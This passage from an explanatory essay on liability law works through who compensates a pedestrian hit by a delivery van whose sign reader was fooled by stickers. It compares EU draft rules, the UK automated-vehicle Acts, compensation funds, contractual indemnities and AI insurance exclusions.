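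For AI systems not on the list, the draft kept fault-based liability but presumed that the operator was at fault. The operator could rebut this by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed the updates. But under Article 8(3), which closely fits the case of the stickers, the operator would still have to pay if a third party had interfered with the system "by modifying its functioning or its effects" and was untraceable or had no money.

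Under this exception, the company could not have avoided paying by arguing that it couldn't detect the attack. Oddly, the exception would also have made a careful company liable for the pedestrian's whole loss if an unknown stranger's stickers had caused the crash, but for none of it if dirt on the sign had. The pedestrian would have wanted to prove an attack, and the company, which held the camera frames, would have wanted to prove an ordinary error. The rule for high-risk systems avoids this because liability doesn't depend on what caused the misreading.

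The Expert Group had also recommended strict liability for technology that operates in public and can typically cause significant harm. It mentions delivery robots as candidates, but not surgical robots, which endanger few people, most of whom already have a contractual claim. The main practical argument for strict liability is that a fault or defect can be hard to prove. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) supports this with case studies that include delivery drones, and argues that an expert could struggle to prove either one even with the defendant's documents, training data and logs. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the risk for which the operator is responsible caused the harm.

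An operator in this sense is anyone who controls the risk and benefits from the operation, so the developer might be one too. The Expert Group distinguishes a "frontend operator", such as the delivery company, from a "backend operator" that continuously supplies updates, maps or other essential support. It would hold only the operator with more control strictly liable. That may be fair to the companies, but the pedestrian would have to find out which one had more control. Under the Parliament's draft, the pedestrian could claim the full amount from any of the operators, who would then divide it according to their control. A backend operator that was also the producer would generally have remained under product liability law.

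In many European countries, the pedestrian already has a similar claim, because the keeper of a motor vehicle is strictly liable. In Germany, the delivery company could avoid paying only if force majeure caused the crash. German courts apply that exception only to outside events, including other people's acts, that nobody could foresee or avert even with the utmost care. The company would have difficulty relying on the exception, because a map check could have averted this crash.

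### No-fault liability for the manufacturer

Van Uytsel and Vargas (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that holding operators liable for errors caused by altered traffic signs would be unfair. They prefer no-fault liability for the car's manufacturer, which they expect to encourage care while keeping the manufacturer's financial risk predictable.

The pedestrian's claim would be easier than under existing product liability rules because it would not depend on whether the sign reader was defective, so nobody would have to decide how many stickers a classifier should be able to withstand. The van's manufacturer would pay the €300,000 and could then try to recover it from the sign reader's developer.

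The fairness objection is convincing for a private owner, who can't inspect or change the classifier. It is weaker for a delivery company that profits from the vans and decides whether a single reading may control their speed. The Expert Group adds that owners would still pay if producers were strictly liable, because producers would include their insurance costs in the price.

The manufacturer can estimate how often its vans will misread dirty signs, but its losses from deliberate attacks may be harder to predict, because one published sticker pattern could cause crashes in every town where it has sold vans. A cap or a fixed scale of payments would limit its liability, but might leave badly injured people without full compensation.

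No-fault manufacturer liability works well in the first row of the cost table and less well in the second. If the manufacturer always pays, the operator has no financial reason to spend €15 on a map service that saves the manufacturer €70. The manufacturer could offer a discount to customers who subscribe, but it would have to check that they kept the service switched on.

*Liability for Robots* (2021) proposes a mixed liability rule that deals with this problem. Operators and victims are responsible for accidents they cause through negligence, and the manufacturer pays for the rest. A delivery company that had switched off its map comparison would pay for the pedestrian's injuries, but if it had taken every reasonable precaution, the manufacturer would pay. "We could not have detected it" could then be part of a good defence for the company, and the pedestrian would still be compensated.

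The drawback is another dispute about negligence, since the manufacturer has a strong incentive to blame the operator. The pedestrian may have to wait for compensation until that dispute is resolved. Lawmakers could avoid the delay by making the manufacturer pay first and letting it recover the money later from a negligent operator.

Van Uytsel and Vargas also suggest building roads that help automated vehicles. For example, a road authority could transmit each speed limit with a digital signature, so that vehicles would not depend on reading the sign. But such a system would involve more companies, any of which might have caused a given crash. Van Uytsel and Vargas warn lawmakers not to leave victims to spend years suing them all.

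### The British rule that the insurer pays first

Under the UK's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured. The vehicle need only have partly caused the accident, so the stranger's contribution doesn't by itself defeat the claim. The pedestrian would not have to prove that the company was negligent or that the reader was defective.

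The insurer can reduce the payment if the pedestrian was also careless, and the Act limits its liability for property damage. Under this rule, it doesn't have to pay for the van or for parcels the van was carrying for customers. It can't use a policy term to avoid paying the pedestrian. If the delivery company had failed to install an update that it knew or should have known was critical to safety, the insurer would still pay the pedestrian, but could recover the money from the company as far as the policy allowed. This gives the company a reason to install updates without reducing the pedestrian's compensation if it fails to do so.

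After the amount is settled, the insurer can claim from anyone else who was liable to the pedestrian for the accident. To recover from the developer, the insurer has to prove what the pedestrian would have had to prove, such as a defect in the reader. If nobody could have expected the reader to withstand these stickers, the insurer loses that claim and bears the €300,000 itself, then recovers some of it through higher premiums. The insurer and the developer, which can both afford experts, therefore dispute the undetectable inputs after the pedestrian has been paid.

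The insurer needs evidence for this second claim. According to Mondaq, the Law Commissions' 2022 report treats access to accident data as something insurers should get in return for paying first. The report also acknowledged tensions between insurers and manufacturers over the data. Jess Scaife of the insurer Intact says motor insurers are not yet ready for the liability and recovery problems of connected and autonomous vehicles (Hughes, 2026, *Intact's Scaife unpicks software liability in motor claims*).

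In a response to the Law Commissions, the actuaries' professional body, IFoA (2021), named hacking as a case in which liability could be hard to establish, particularly where someone's own negligence had contributed. Stickers raise a further question because the stranger leaves the software untouched. That difference shouldn't affect the pedestrian's claim, which under the Act depends on whether the van was driving itself and caused the accident.

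The scheme has two gaps. First, it covers only vehicles that can drive themselves without needing a person to monitor them. If a driver was responsible for the van while the sign reader set its speed, the pedestrian would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim. Second, according to New Law Journal, a person injured by an uninsured automated vehicle cannot easily get compensation. The Motor Insurers' Bureau normally pays when an uninsured driver injures someone, but its agreements require a driver. The Law Commissions recommended closing this gap before the government authorises self-driving vehicles.

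The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the rule that the insurer pays first, but changes when it applies. It replaces the list of automated vehicles that the government had to publish under the 2018 Act with formal authorisation, and counts a vehicle as driving itself while an authorised automation feature is engaged. That should be easier to establish from the van's records than whether anyone needed to monitor the van. According to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government will also be able to issue redress notices to the regulated companies behind these vehicles.

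So far, the rule has had little practical effect. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) reported in February that the government had never published a list under the 2018 Act, and forecast that most of the 2024 Act's operating rules would start in the second half of 2027.

### Compensation funds

A compensation fund can pay victims when no insurer or liable company is available. The Expert Group saw no need for new funds if its liability rules worked properly, with two exceptions. Where insurance is compulsory, it recommended a fund for harm caused by unidentified or uninsured technology, modelled on European arrangements for motor accidents. It also suggested treating people who suffer serious injuries from cybercrime like victims of violent crime, who can receive public compensation in EU countries.

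The second proposal might not help the pedestrian. It would apply only if the cybercrime was equivalent to a violent crime, and hacking law is poorly suited to stickers on a sign. A stranger who wanted vans to hit people would be a violent criminal by any ordinary standard, but one who only wanted to see whether the trick worked might not be. Since the police never found the stranger, the pedestrian would have to prove what an unknown person intended. A fund for altered signs would work better if it required proof only that someone altered the sign and that the alteration caused the injury.

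*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposes a fund as a way around the disagreement about who should be liable for AI. The European Parliament rejected a publicly funded EU scheme as the way to fill gaps in insurance, but encouraged countries to set up temporary funds for exceptional events where losses far exceed the caps.

Losses too large for one insurer are easier to imagine from a software attack than from stickers that fool a classifier. Stickers usually affect one place at a time, though a downloadable pattern could spread quickly. *The Liability for Cybersecurity Breaches of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* discusses Joshua Prior's proposal for a central fund to cover mass hacking, and examines reinsurance pools, in which insurers share such losses, as an alternative.

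Funds do little to encourage prevention. If the levy is the same for every van, the delivery company saves nothing by installing a map check. Basing the levy on past claims doesn't help much, because attacks are too rare. If each van has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a claim over its working life, a fleet of 1,000 vans would expect only 0.1 claims in that time, so most careless fleets would have no claims. A fund or insurer would learn more by asking whether each van has a map check and a speed cap, and could charge less for vans that do.

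### How contracts move the loss

The party that compensates the pedestrian can pass some or all of the cost to its business partners. When many companies are involved, it can be hard to work out which is at fault. A lawyer quoted by Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, welcomed the Expert Group's answer to this problem and expected it to encourage companies to divide responsibility by contract in advance.

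The delivery company could ask the developer for an indemnity, a promise to reimburse it for claims that the sign reader causes. Suppose the developer agrees but caps its liability at the price of the readers, which is €200,000 for 500 vans at €400 each. If the company pays the pedestrian €300,000, it recovers €200,000 and bears the remaining €100,000. If the cap applies to all claims under the contract combined, the company recovers nothing after a second crash.

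The contract's wording matters as much as the cap. If an indemnity covers "defects", the parties can still dispute whether a reader that stickers can fool is defective. An exclusion for "unauthorised access" probably wouldn't cover the stickers, because the stranger who placed them never entered the system, but an exclusion for "acts of third parties" probably would. A company that wants protection from adversarial examples should have the contract cover wrong readings, whatever their cause.

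A liability cap agreed between two companies doesn't limit an injured pedestrian's claim against the developer. Under the EU's 2024 directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to reduce its liability to an injured person. But the directive lets a manufacturer that builds software into its product agree not to seek recourse against the software's developer if that developer is a small company. If a van's manufacturer made such an agreement with the start-up that supplied its sign-reading software, the manufacturer might have to bear the whole loss.

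In Britain, the insurer's statutory claim against the developer is based on the developer's liability to the pedestrian, so a liability cap in the purchase contract probably wouldn't reduce it. A developer with enough bargaining power could still require the delivery company to indemnify it. The insurer would pay the pedestrian, the developer would repay the insurer, and the company would repay the developer. The company might then need separate cover, because many liability policies exclude obligations the policyholder has taken on by contract.

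Recourse also becomes harder as more companies share responsibility. Suppose a court assigns 20% of the €300,000 to the delivery company, 50% to the van's manufacturer, 20% to the reader's developer and 10% to a map provider. The delivery company has paid the pedestrian in full and wants €240,000 back. Normally it must collect each share separately, so if the map provider is bankrupt, the delivery company loses €30,000. The Expert Group would let it collect the full €240,000 from any one of the other three if they had supplied their parts as a single commercial or technological unit. The members of the unit would then bear the bankruptcy risk, and they are better placed than the delivery company to check one another's finances.

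The Parliament's draft protected the pedestrian during these disputes by barring an operator from seeking recourse until it had paid the victim everything it owed. The Expert Group would also let an operator claim against a producer that failed to build in logging, if the operator had to pay because the records were missing.

### Insurance and AI exclusions

Insurance can fail at two points, when a policy excludes the loss and when the insurer's own protection doesn't respond.

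American insurers have started to exclude AI from some business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, including a version for product liability. These exclusions apply to systems that create content such as text or images. They would probably apply to an assistant that wrongly described a dangerous drug as safe, but not to a sign reader that chooses from a fixed list of speed limits. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion, which applies to almost any use or development of AI, for several kinds of management and professional liability policy.

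A broad exclusion in the developer's insurance policy can make the indemnity it gives the delivery company almost worthless. If a small developer owes the delivery company €200,000 and has neither insurance nor savings, the company is left with a claim in the developer's bankruptcy. The company should therefore ask to see the developer's policy as well as the indemnity. An exclusion in the delivery company's own motor policy is less of a risk to the pedestrian where compulsory insurance rules override it, as those in the 2018 Act do for self-driving vehicles.

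Insurers buy reinsurance to cover their own largest losses, and how much they recover after an attack can depend on whether the resulting crashes count as one event. Browne Jacobson's *The Word* (2024) warns that reinsurers may treat a cyberattack on several vehicles as separate incidents. Suppose the stranger puts the same stickers on signs across a city, causing ten crashes that cost €300,000 each, and the insurer's reinsurance covers the part of any event above €1 million. The reinsurer pays €2 million of the €3 million total if the crashes count as one event, but nothing if they count as ten, because no single crash reaches the threshold. Motor insurers could agree with their reinsurers in advance whether crashes count together when they have the same attacker, the same sticker pattern or the same weakness in a sign reader.
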